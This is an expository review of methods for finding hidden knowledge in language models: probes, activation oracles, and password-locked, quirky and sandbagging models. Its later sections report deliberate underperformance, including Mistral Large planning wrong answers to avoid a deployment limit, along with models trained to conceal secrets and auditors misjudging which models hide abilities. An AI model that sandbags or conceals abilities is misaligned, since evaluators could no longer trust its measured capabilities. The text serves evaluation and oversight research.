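More recent work compares probes with what someone could learn without access to the model's internal states. Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from their logic task, so that the model read only the proposed conclusion. A probe on these hidden states still ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 82% of the time, compared with 96% when the model had also read the premises. Much of the signal therefore came from how plausible the conclusion sounded. But when the invalid conclusions used the same words as the valid ones in swapped roles, the probe ranked them correctly 59% of the time without the premises and 92% with them, so the model had also computed something about whether the conclusion followed.

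They also tested models that wrote their own conclusions. For a model with 4 billion weights, ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and completeness, separated right answers from wrong ones better than the hidden states did (0.947 against 0.818, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). These models mostly failed by writing fragments, so their mistakes were visible in the text.

A good method should also find no knowledge when the model has none. To test this, Villuri and colleagues described an ant's moves on a grid and asked whether the ant ended at a given position. The wrong positions were the right answers to other questions, so the position alone gave no clue. On paths of four to six moves, the probe reached only 0.58 and the model's own output scores 0.54. On paths of two or three moves, which the model could partly follow, they reached 0.70 and 0.59.

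A second model can also serve as the outsider. *Masked by Consensus* trained probes to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly. One probe was trained on that model's hidden states, and others on the hidden states of different models reading the same questions. On the full test sets, the best outside probe did about as well as the model's own probe for two of three models on factual questions, and for all three in mathematics. This is partly because two models usually succeed and fail on the same questions.

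When the experimenters kept only questions that one of the two models got right and the other got wrong, a probe of the model's own hidden states had an advantage of about 5% over a probe of the other model's hidden states on factual questions, and none in mathematics. This choice of questions handicaps the second probe, because any sign it detects that the other model succeeded now means that the first model failed. The 5% is therefore evidence that models have some private information, but it isn't a reliable estimate of how much that information would help on ordinary questions.

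### The measure used in "Inside-Out"

Gekhman and colleagues designed *Inside-Out* to test whether a model's hidden states single out the right answer, and not just whether they predict failure. They measure how well a score ranks the possible answers to the same question:

K = (correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all correct–incorrect pairs)

Scoring answers at random gives an average K of 0.5. A K of 1, called full knowledge, means every correct answer scores above every incorrect one.

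They compare two kinds of score. An external score uses only the probabilities the model gives to tokens. They tried three: the probability of writing the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and P(True), the probability the model gives to "correct" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. An internal score may use hidden states, and theirs was a probe. By their definition, a model has hidden knowledge if the internal score has a significantly higher average K than every external score.

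One of their questions asks who makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma-2-9B's candidate answers included two correct ones:

| Candidate | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
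| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs. The probability of writing the answer ranks Volvo above three incorrect answers and Volvo Buses above none, so K is 3/8. P(True) ranks five pairs correctly, because its tie between Volvo Buses and BMW Group does not count. The probe ranks all eight correctly, although it gives even the correct answers a probability below 0.5. K depends only on the order of the answers, so a badly placed cut-off of the kind that Villuri and colleagues found cannot create a gap between the scores.

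### The experiment and its results

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions each. The questions asked who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product, and which music label represents an artist. For each question, they collected the greedy answer and 1,000 sampled answers, and added the reference answer if the model had not produced it, which was the case for 64% of the questions. Another language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, judged each answer against the reference.

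They trained the probe on 2,000 other questions on the same four subjects, all of which the model had answered correctly with greedy decoding. For each question, they used that correct answer and an incorrect one sampled at a temperature of 2. They chose questions the model could answer because a probe trained on a mixture of questions it could and couldn't answer might learn to tell whether the model knows about a subject at all, instead of which answer is right.

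The probe had a higher average K than all three external scores for every model and every kind of question, and all 12 differences were statistically significant. Its average relative lead over the best external score was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. P(True) was always the best external score, so the models could recognise more correct answers than they were likely to write.

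On 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 samples was correct. On 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the reference answer first although the model had not produced it in any sample. On 7.2% of all questions, the model also gave that answer a probability below 1%. An answer missing from 1,000 samples could still have a probability of up to 0.3%, at 95% confidence, so these answers are very rare, but the model may still be able to produce them.

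### Could the earlier errors explain it?

Random guessing is unlikely to explain the probe's success. If a question has m incorrect candidates and one correct one, a random score ranks the correct one first with probability 1/(m + 1). For the questions about marriage, the judge's totals imply an average of more than 200 different candidates per question. Random ranking would therefore succeed on well under 1% of typical questions, while the probe succeeded on about a sixth of the questions with no correct sample.

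Partial knowledge is harder to rule out. A probe that favours names from the right country and period could rank someone's real husband first without any information about the marriage. The wording of the answers might also help the probe. The correct training answers all matched the answer key's wording, while the incorrect ones came from high-temperature sampling, which produces odder text. A probe could therefore learn to favour names written as they are in the key, which is how the added reference answers are written.

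A decoy would test both of these explanations for the answers that the model never produced. For each question, the experimenters could take the reference answer from another question of the same kind, chosen to fit the same country and period, and add it to the candidate answers. The decoy would have the right form, and the model would usually not have produced it either. If the probe ranked the true answer first on 9% of questions and the decoy first on 6%, most of the result would not depend on the model knowing the answer.

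Grading errors probably matter less here than in many experiments. People checked 1,080 of the judge's verdicts, and their results imply that it accepted only about 0.04% of incorrect answers to the questions about marriage. The number of correct answers it rejected is less certain. People found no mistakes among 135 rejected answers to these questions, but that is compatible with an error rate of up to 2.2%, or about 6,900 of the more than 311,000 rejected answers. That would be twice as many correct answers as the judge accepted, and some questions that seemed to have no correct sample might have had one.

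The training labels are a more serious concern. The probe learned from 4,000 labelled examples about the same four subjects as the test, while the external scores had no training. Gekhman and colleagues removed test questions from the training set, so the probe could not have memorized their answers. But a record label or manufacturer can be the right answer to many questions, and a probe could learn which ones are right most often. This explanation is less plausible for marriages, where answers rarely repeat, and the probe also outperformed the external scores there. A fairer comparison would be with a classifier trained on the same examples, using the three external scores, the text of the answer and how often the model produced it.

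Gekhman and colleagues sampled the test questions at random from those on the four subjects, rather than selecting ones the model had failed, so regression to the mean is not a problem. However, they dropped about 8% of the questions because every sampled answer was correct. K would have been 1 on these for both kinds of score. If K averaged 0.50 and 0.70 on the other questions, including the dropped ones would lower the relative gap from 40% to 34%. They also used only one wording of each question, although their full definition averages K over paraphrases. A different wording might have raised the external scores.

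Finally, they used the probe to choose one of the 1,000 sampled answers without the answer key. These are averages over the three models:

| How the answer was chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random from the samples | 13.3% |
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| Most common sample | 22.0% |
| Highest probability | 22.3% |
| Highest probe score | 23.7% |
| Highest probe score, with the reference answer added | 32.0% |
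| A correct sample whenever there was one, using the key | 44.3% |

The probe's 23.7% is real navigation, because the test answers played no part in the choice. But it is only 1.4 points better than choosing the most probable answer. By the measure of recovery used earlier for judges, the probe captured 34% of the possible gain over a random choice, and choosing the most probable answer captured 29%. The comparison leaves out P(True), the best of the external scores. No one could achieve the 32.0% in practice, since it requires adding the right answer to the list.

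*Inside-Out* is therefore good evidence that these models' hidden states contain information about correct answers that the three output scores miss. It is weaker evidence that a model fully knows an answer it never produces, because the test of that claim compares one added answer with candidates from a different source.

Experiments by Villuri and colleagues suggest that the gap may also depend on the task. On their logic problems, the probe's advantage over the model's output scores fell from 0.076 for a model with 0.6 billion weights to 0.008 for one with 8 billion. Gekhman and colleagues found much larger gaps in models of about 8 billion weights, but on questions about obscure facts.

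### Stored but hard to recall

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), some of whom also wrote *Inside-Out*, later studied the same problem without probes. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, they tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it in the original article, and as known if the model could also answer four separate questions about it. Two of these questions asked for the fact in reverse, so a model that had to name the club where a band first played might also have to name the band that first played at the club.

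The best models had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but could not recall 25–33% of them without first writing out some reasoning. Reasoning let models recall 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly. Calderon and colleagues suggest that a model may be able to state, in the right context, knowledge that seems accessible only through its hidden states.

Different standards for encoding and knowledge create part of the gap between them. A model had to pass only one of two tests for encoding, but all four tests for knowledge. Suppose it has a 90% chance of passing each of the six tests, independently of the others. It would encode 99% of the facts but know only 66%, even though the tests are equally hard. In practice, a model's results on the same fact are related, so the effect is smaller, but the percentages still depend on how many tests each standard requires as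 well as on the models. The passage before a fact may also help a model work out the answer, although the experimenters tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, examined how reasoning helps with simple facts that need no deduction. They compared the same models with reasoning on and off, using up to 100 attempts per question. Reasoning raised coverage for all three models on both sets of questions, and in some cases nearly doubled it. Reasoning could raise coverage just by making guesses more varied, but it also improved accuracy with a single attempt.

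One experiment replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This text contains no facts, yet single-attempt accuracy rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so some of the gain came from the extra computation. Another experiment extracted the facts the model had mentioned while reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the gain in coverage.

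These results make it more plausible that a model can hold an answer it almost never gives. They do not confirm that the probe was right about particular questions, because the experiments used different models. A direct test would take the questions on which the probe ranked a missing answer first and check whether a better prompt or unrelated text leads the model to give that answer more often than it gives a matched decoy.

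### Models trained to give wrong answers

Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by building a model whose knowledge they can verify. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained the name Bob. In the addition task, for example, the model had to accept a sum whose first digit was one too high when the prompt contained Bob's name. Its answers to prompts with Alice's name showed that it could still add correctly.

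This design separates two things that a probe might learn. In Alice's context, a probe that detects the truth and one that predicts the model's answer give the same results. In Bob's context they disagree. Mallen and colleagues therefore trained probes only on Alice's examples and tested them on Bob's. They measured

share of the gap recovered = (probe's score − untruthful score) / (truthful score − untruthful score)

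Each score is again the chance that the probe ranks a true statement above a false one. The untruthful score comes from a probe trained to follow Bob's answers, and the truthful score from one trained on correct answers in Alice's context.

The best probe recovered 89% of the gap. When trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest, it recovered 75%. The untruthful and truthful scores there averaged 0.53 and 0.87, so 75% corresponds to a score of about 0.79. Excluding two subjects where the gap was too small to measure well, results ranged from 40% on science questions to 92% on sentiment and on one other task. Probes on the middle layers carried over to Bob's context more reliably than those on later layers.

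The experiments also support Farquhar's objection. CCS recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy examples, but only 15% when trained on all the examples, including Bob's. Another unsupervised method's recovery fell from 54% to 36%. With both characters in the training data, the examples also differed in prominent ways other than truth, which the methods could pick up instead.

Quirky models show that a probe can find the correct answer in a context where the model gives a different one. But light training on a single name may leave the original computation largely intact. A model that learned to give wrong answers in another way might not represent the correct answer in such an accessible form. The tasks also required only a choice between two answers, which is far easier than ranking a person's spouse among hundreds of names.

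### Activation oracles

A probe predicts only the property it was trained to predict. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's hidden states as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language, so a researcher could ask it what the other model is about to recommend without collecting labels for that question.

Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, explain how the hidden states get in. The model under study reads a prompt, and the experimenter records its hidden states at the last ten tokens. The oracle's own prompt contains ten placeholder tokens. At each of these, the experimenter replaces the oracle's hidden state r with

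r + s‖r‖ · h / ‖h‖

Here h is the recorded hidden state, ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector, and s sets the strength. The formula keeps the direction of h but changes its length to suit the oracle. The oracle is trained on about a million examples to describe such inputs.

An activation oracle's answers are easy to read, but *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) lists three common problems that make them hard to trust. An oracle may invent details, or give an answer too vague to check. It may also reconstruct the text the model was reading and answer from that, in which case it has found only what the text itself would show.

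### How much the wording matters

Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, tested an oracle on a case with a known answer. Qwen3-8B had to say whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The user wants to wash the car, so the right answer is to drive, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs. Jo took 16 of those runs and gave the oracle hidden states from the point where the model was writing its recommendation. The oracle should easily have found the answer there. Its success depended on the question:

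| Question to the oracle | "Walk" detected, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| What answer is this model going to give? | 2 |
| What is the model recommending? | 7 |
| Is the model going to say walk or drive? | 11 |

The hidden states were the same each time. A researcher who used only the first question might have concluded that the states contained no sign of the answer.

The third question offers only two options, so an oracle could often be right just by favouring one of them. Jo therefore tested it on hidden states from unrelated texts, such as recipes and arithmetic. Of 23 clear answers, 19 were "drive" and only four were "walk". Unlike a "walk" answer, a "drive" answer therefore provides little information. When Jo applied the oracle to hidden states from just before the recommendation, it answered "walk" in 15 of 22 runs, including five of the six in which the model went on to recommend driving.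 The model may have leaned towards walking until late in its reasoning, although the oracle's answers also depended partly on the nearby words.

This result comes from one question put to one model, with hidden states from only one layer. With 11 hits in 16, the true hit rate could be from about 41% to 89%. But the change from 2 hits to 11 is large enough to show that a failed reading is weak evidence unless the same wording has worked on a known case.

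### Can an oracle tell when it is right?

Torrielli and colleagues tested four oracles on models trained to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it. There were 20 possible words, so guessing would succeed 5% of the time. They compared free answers with forced choice, in which the oracle gives a probability to each of the 20 words and the experimenters take the highest. They also checked how well different measures of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 means no better than chance:

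| Oracle | Free answer correct | Forced choice correct | Separation by stated confidence | by agreement among 20 samples | by forced-choice probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4% | 64.6% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.4% | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.7% | 59.0% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43.3% | 55.0% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

Asking an oracle for a confidence score from 0 to 100 was useless. Gemma-2-9B's oracle answered 100 almost every time. Agreement among repeated answers was much more informative. Forced choice did best, partly because most wrong free answers were generic words such as "secret" or "password", which were not on the list of choices. But forced choice requires the researcher to know the possible answers in advance, and someone looking for an unknown secret usually doesn't know them.

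Each figure comes from 6,000 samples, but these involve only 20 secret words, and accuracy varied about tenfold between words. The figures are therefore a less reliable guide to how an oracle would do on a new secret than the sample size suggests. Accuracy also depends on the layer. In a test of Qwen3.6-27B's oracle, it was 41% with hidden states from three quarters of the way through the model and 6% with those from halfway.

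Bauer and colleagues found that a poor cut-off can also hide what an oracle detects. When asked whether a model was flattering the user, one oracle answered "No" so often that it was right only 50% of the time. Yet the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No" ranked a case of flattery above a case without it 83% of the time. This ranking also changed less than accuracy did when the question was reworded. On the secret-word task, the researchers kept an answer only if at least eight of ten samples agreed. That left 19.4% of the cases, and 94.3% of those answers were right, compared with 46.6% without the filter.

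### Checks for the remaining 160 questions

If the researcher wants to probe her model on questions it never answered correctly, she should train the probe on different topics from the ones she tests it on. A probe trained on books and record labels cannot use the names of popular record companies to answer questions about marriages. She should also run a control task in which each possible answer gets a fixed random label. If the probe learns these labels almost as well as the real ones, the probe can succeed by memorising names.

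She then needs an external scorer trained on the same labelled examples. It should use everything available without the hidden states, including the model's output probabilities, its P(True) scores and the text of each answer. A scorer trained on another model's hidden states is a useful but demanding second comparison, because a stronger model may know the answers. Failing to beat that scorer would not show that her own model doesn't know them.

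If she uses an oracle, she needs known cases for every wording and layer she plans to use. She could train copies of her model to hold particular facts without stating them, and check how often the oracle finds each one. She should also ask the oracle the same question about copies that were never taught the fact, to see how often it gives that answer anyway. If she tries several wordings, she should choose one using some of the known facts and measure its hit rate on the others before applying it to the 160 questions.

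## How should an experiment test for hidden knowledge?

The researcher needs a new experiment in which the altered copies of her model answer fresh questions and have to outperform simpler ways of getting the same answers. Correcting the total of 240 wouldn't fix her study, because she deliberately selected questions the model had got wrong and outputs that were right.

### The study redesigned

She first draws 1,030 questions at random from a large pool and keeps them all. She assigns 200 at random to a selection set and the other 830 to a test set. If several questions concern the same fact, she puts them in the same set.

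On the selection set, she finds a prompt, temperature and length limit that suit the unchanged model. She also makes 1,000 randomly altered copies and keeps the 50 that score best. She then makes no further changes and writes down the settings, the rule for choosing a final answer, the treatment of ambiguous answers, the smallest gain worth claiming and the statistical test. If she publishes this plan before the test, readers can check whether she followed it. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, offers a protocol for registering AI evaluations in advance. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes the institute's checklist for its own experiments, which covers the choice of baseline, a pilot study and the reporting of negative results.

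She then puts all 830 test questions through four conditions:

| Condition | Source of the answers | Attempts per question |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer | Unchanged model, greedy decoding | 1 |
| Unaided resampling | Unchanged model, random sampling | 50 |
| Random intervention | 50 altered copies picked at random, with changes of the same size | 50, one per copy |
| Intervention under test | The 50 selected copies | 50, one per copy |

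The greedy condition has one attempt because further attempts would only repeat it. In the other conditions, the final answer is the most common of the 50 answers. A program groups answers that differ only in form, using rules that don't depend on the answer key.

Comparing resampling with the greedy answer shows what the unchanged model can do with more attempts. Comparing the random copies with resampling shows the effect of disturbing the model, and comparing the selected copies with the random ones shows the effect of selection. An experimenter who tests a steering vector against a random one of the same length should also report how many answers each vector changes, because vectors of equal length can disturb the model by different amounts.

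The vote leaves at most 3,320 final answers to grade, compared with 20,000 outputs in the original study, so people can grade every one without knowing which condition it came from.

### What each result would mean

The percentages below are made up. Each is the share of test questions with a correct final answer. We assume that her intervals rule out chance for every difference shown.

| Greedy | Resampling | Random copies | Selected copies | What she can conclude |
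|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | The method brings out nothing she can detect. The knowledge may still be there, unless the method reliably works on known cases. |
| 40% | 52% | 52% | 52% | The model has information that its greedy answers miss, and resampling is enough to show it. |
| 40% | 40% | 52% | 52% | Disturbing the model helps, but selecting the copies does not. An unsuitable format or training to withhold answers may be holding the model back. |
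| 40% | 40% | 40% | 52% | The selected copies do better on new questions. She still has to check that they don't just favour the right format or the most common answer. |
| 40% | 46% | 46% | 52% | Resampling accounts for half of the gain over the greedy answer, and selection for the other half. |
| 40% | 52% | 45% | 45% | The model has information that its greedy answers miss, but altering it does more harm than good. |

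An experiment can therefore give good evidence of hidden knowledge even when its intervention fails. In the second and last rows, the researcher would have to drop her claim about the altered copies but could keep a claim about what the model knows.

The selected copies might also do better on the selection set but not on the test set, which would mean she had picked copies that scored well by chance. Or they might include a right answer among their 50 attempts more often, without that answer winning the vote more often. More varied guessing could cause that, so she would need a guessing baseline before drawing a conclusion.

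### How many questions she needs

Each condition uses the same questions, so the experimenter can compare the results question by question. McNemar's test compares two conditions using only the questions that the model answers correctly under one and wrongly under the other. The remaining questions don't favour either condition. If the conditions are equally good, each question the test uses is equally likely to favour either one.

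Let D be the share of questions on which the two conditions disagree, and d the gain she wants to detect. The number of questions is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (D − d²) / d²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to a power of 80%, which means an 80% chance of detecting the gain if it is real. Suppose the conditions disagree on 20% of questions and the true gain is 5 points. The intervention then turns 12.5% of the answers from wrong to right and 7.5% from right to wrong. The formula gives 7.85 × 0.1975 / 0.0025, or about 620 questions. Other values give very different numbers:

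| Questions on which the conditions disagree | To detect 3 points | 5 points | 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 860 | 310 | 70 |
| 20% | 1,740 | 620 | 150 |
| 40% | 3,480 | 1,250 | 310 |

Pairing, which means asking the same questions in both conditions, greatly reduces the number of questions an experimenter needs. If she used different questions for each condition, and the true accuracies were 40% and 45%, she would need about 1,530 questions per condition to detect the difference.

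She needs more than 620 questions because the selected copies have to beat both resampling and the random copies. With 80% power for each comparison, her chance of passing both could be as low as 60%. Raising the power of each to 90% guarantees at least an 80% chance of passing both. This replaces 0.84 with 1.28 in the calculation and raises the total to about 830 questions. She doesn't have to make either test stricter, because the claim requires both to succeed.

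Suppose the selected copies are right and resampling is wrong on 104 of the 830 questions, and the reverse is true on 62. The gain is 42 questions, or 5.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 8 points. The 20% disagreement rate was an assumption, so she should estimate it in a pilot on the selection set. If she runs resampling twice there, she can also measure how often the vote changes between runs of the same method.

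### When each question has many attempts

She may also want to report the average accuracy of all 50 outputs, because an intervention can make right answers more common without changing which answer wins the vote. Her interval then has to account for the clustering of outputs within questions.

If n is the number of questions and k the number of attempts at each in each condition, the standard error of the average gain is

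√[(variance of the true gain between questions + sampling variance / k) / n]

More attempts reduce only the sampling part. Suppose the true gain varies between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the average value of p(1 − p) is 0.15 in both conditions, which makes the sampling variance 0.30:

| Questions | Attempts per question | Outputs per condition | Standard error, in points |
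|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 2.9 |
| 400 | 10 | 4,000 | 1.3 |
| 400 | 50 | 20,000 | 1.1 |
| 800 | 10 | 8,000 | 0.9 |

With 400 questions, even unlimited attempts at each one would leave a standard error of 1.0. Eight thousand outputs over 800 questions give a more precise result than 20,000 outputs over 400.

The bootstrap is a simple way to calculate the interval. A program draws questions at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the original set. It takes all the outputs for each drawn question in both conditions and recalculates the gain. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the gains form the interval. If several questions concern one fact, the program should draw them as a group. The 50 random copies are also only one random sample, so she should repeat that condition with new copies.

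### Models that hide something on purpose

If every condition scores 40%, the model may have no hidden knowledge, or the method may be unable to find it. A positive control helps distinguish between these explanations. The experimenter trains a model to hold back an ability or fact that it demonstrably has, then checks whether the method recovers it.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built an early set of such controls in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They count a model as having an ability if a reasonable prompt can elicit it without supplying it. For translating French words, a prompt to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but one containing a French–English dictionary is not. Their models performed well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise imitated a much weaker model. Performance with the password showed what each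 model could do, and performance without it was the starting point. As with the quirky models, a method's success is the share of the gap between them that it closes. If the score is 5% without the password, 85% with it and 61% after elicitation, the method has closed 70% of the gap.

Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on correct demonstrations without using the password. For tasks with long answers, such as programming, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. One example can't teach a model to program, so the ability must have been there already. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. When they had no good demonstrations, the researchers could only reward right answers. This recovered most of the programming ability but worked less well in mathematics, because the locked model rarely produced a right solution to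 reward.

They also trained the locked models on the weak model's own answers, which should not have helped, but accuracy still rose slightly on two of the four tasks. An experimenter who uses further training as the intervention therefore needs to compare it with equally long training on uninformative examples, for the same reason that the researcher needs random copies.

### Noise as a test for hidden ability

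Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, tested random changes to a model's weights, the technique in the 400-question study. Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. They used models that a prompt told to answer badly and models with a password lock, and measured

improvement ratio = best score with noise / score without noise

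The best score came from a sweep of about 100 noise strengths, each tried with five random draws. The ratio ranged from 1.00 to 1.14 for models not told or trained to underperform, and from 1.18 to 10.29 for models that were. Both groups had the same number of chances to get a high score by luck, so the winner's curse alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

However, the ratio is a poor measure of how much ability the noise recovered. In many of these tests, the prompt told the model to get multiple-choice questions wrong. A model that knows the answers might obey and score 5%. If noise then made it guess among four options, it would score 25%, and the ratio would be 5 even though the noise hadn't recovered any answers. The low starting score would itself be evidence of knowledge, because a model can't score far below chance without some information about which options are right. The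 tests on open-ended school mathematics avoid this problem. In those tests, a password-locked model had a ratio of 5.0, with a standard error of 1.7, compared with 1.0 when the prompt included the password.

The ordinary models also started with higher scores, so they had less room to improve. A better comparison would be a weak model that performs as well as it can and starts with the same score as the underperforming model.

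In the most realistic test, Mistral Large found a note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well at mathematics. Nobody told it to underperform, but it solved only 20 of 30 problems. Two noisy copies solved all 30. With so few problems, the model's true accuracy could have been as high as about 80%. In that case, there would have been a 46% chance that at least one of 500 equally accurate copies solved every problem, if their errors were independent. The clearest evidence that the model deliberately underperformed is its written reasoning, in which it planned to give a wrong answer to stay within the limit.

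### Later tests with planted secrets

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Felix Hofstätter and colleagues compared ordinary password-locked models with a more robust version, whose training disrupted the internal states behind the hidden ability to make it harder to recover. The baseline was again the locked model, and performance with the password showed how much ability there was to recover. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, prompting recovered the hidden ability in both kinds of model, but steering did not. On programming tasks, only further training recovered it from the more robust models. A researcher who had tested prompting only on the multiple-choice questions would have expected it to work on the programming tasks too.

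In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński and colleagues planted facts instead of abilities. Besides the models that hid the user's gender, they trained models to give hints about a secret word and a model to follow encoded instructions without revealing them. A smaller model, the auditor, then had to name the secret. In the baseline test, the auditor saw only an ordinary question and reply. Its success rate exceeded 90% for the gender and the encoded instructions when the experimenters wrote the opening of the trained model's reply or had that model continue the user's side of the conversation. These methods worked less well for the secret word, where reading the model's internal states worked best.

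The 90% figures need some adjustment. Random guesses of the gender are right half the time, so 90% is equivalent to 80% after correcting for chance. For the encoded instruction, the auditor made five guesses and a judge with the right answer kept the best score. Every method was scored this way, so the rule does not favour one over another, but someone without the answer could not tell which guess was best.

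Cywiński and colleagues also read the internal states of the original models, before the training that planted the secrets. These readings did not help the auditor, except with encoded instructions, which the original model could already partly decode. The successful readings therefore came from the planted secret, not just the question. Random noise, here added to the hidden states instead of the weights, helped only slightly, because the garbled replies sometimes contained clues such as emojis associated with one gender. Noise that exposes deliberate underperformance may fail to reveal a secret fact, so the positive control has to hide the same kind of thing that the experiment tests for.

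### A test that includes innocent models

A method that finds every planted secret may also report secrets in models that have none. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave testers five models without telling them which were hiding abilities. Two were, and the other three were doing their best but had distracting habits or an unusual structure. To count as hiding, a model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with its password on at least one test, and the difference had to be significant under McNemar's test on 100 questions. A 10-point gain on 100 questions is significant if 15 answers improve and 5 get worse (p = 0.04), but not if 20 improve and 10 get worse (p = 0.10).

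The testers had 160 person-hours to study the models by reading transcripts, varying prompts and using probes. They classified one model correctly, suspected all three models that were hiding nothing, and judged one that was hiding something to be the only model fit for deployment. They put a 95% probability on one of the three hiding something, when it was an ordinary small model with inactive layers added to make it look larger.

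With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, the team classified two correctly. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the full performance of both hiding models, although the team ran out of time to try it on the task where one of them underperformed. The training recovered abilities well, but it could not reliably show whether a model had been hiding them, because it also raised the scores of some models that were not hiding anything.

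Taylor and colleagues used one team and ten models, including a practice round, which is too few to estimate error rates. But the results show why the researcher needs innocent cases. She can invent 300 facts about fictional people, so that no model could have met them before, and train a copy of her model on some of them:

- 100 facts that the copy learns well and then learns to withhold.
- 100 facts that it meets only once or twice, so that it rarely recalls them.
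- 100 facts that it never sees.

She then applies her 50 selected sets of weight changes to this copy and compares the results with those from resampling. A useful method should recover some of the facts the copy learned but do no better than guessing on facts the copy was never trained on.

### Do planted secrets resemble natural ones?

Positive controls can make a method look better than it would on an ordinary model. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much the result depends on how the control is trained. A model organism is a model deliberately trained to show a particular behaviour, by analogy with laboratory mice. The study used seven training methods to give two small models one of three quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. This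 produced 61 models, with the training adjusted so that different versions of the same quirk appeared about equally often.

Activation oracles identified the quirk in 41.1% of readings on average. Szablewski and colleagues then trained new models of the other type on the first models' outputs. These students showed the quirks about as often as their teachers, but the oracles' success rate fell to 16.3%, and to only 5.6% for students whose teachers had learned the quirk from pairs of better and worse answers. Putting such pairs into the model's original training, which is closer to how a natural habit might arise, also tended to make the quirk hard to find. The order of the training data made little difference, and mixing in unrelated data, which should make the training more realistic, had no consistent effect.

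These models had only about a billion weights, and what they had was a preference for Italian food rather than a withheld fact. But similar behaviour does not guarantee similar internal states, so a method's success on one kind of control is weak evidence that it will work on others. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each method on models trained in many ways, including some trained on another model's outputs.

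Natural hidden knowledge may differ even more. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that a password lock can be a simple switch, while an ordinary model may fail to show an ability for complicated reasons. When they trained small models with the lock from the start instead of adding it later, unlocking them took two to four times as many examples, though still only a small number. A model may have no such switch for an obscure fact that appeared twice in its training data. It might lack a strong enough link between the question and the answer, and removing a habit of concealment would not create one. Facts that a copy of the model learns only weakly are a better control for this case than a password.

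Models that developers have censored are an intermediate option. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) describes elicitation experiments on censored Chinese models, which withhold information for reasons unrelated to any experiment. But the experimenters didn't plant the facts, so they need separate evidence that the model knows each one.

### Missing knowledge that is there

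The opposite error is to conclude that a model lacks knowledge when the method has missed it. A failed search is stronger evidence that the knowledge is absent if the method usually succeeds on known cases. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden quirk, and an activation oracle finds nothing in one reading. If the oracle detects 41.1% of such quirks and never raises a false alarm, the probability falls to 37%. If it detects only 16.3%, the probability falls to 46%.

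Many controls with planted knowledge are needed to show that a method is reliable, even if it succeeds on all of them. A method that succeeds on 10 out of 10 independent controls may have a true success rate as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. With 30 out of 30, the lower limit is about 90%. These limits apply to other hidden knowledge only if it is as easy to find as the planted knowledge.

In most research, missing hidden knowledge leads to a disappointing published result, but in a safety evaluation it may lead a developer to release a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs. According to UK AISI, research suggests that elicitation techniques, such as better prompts and tools, can improve performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would.

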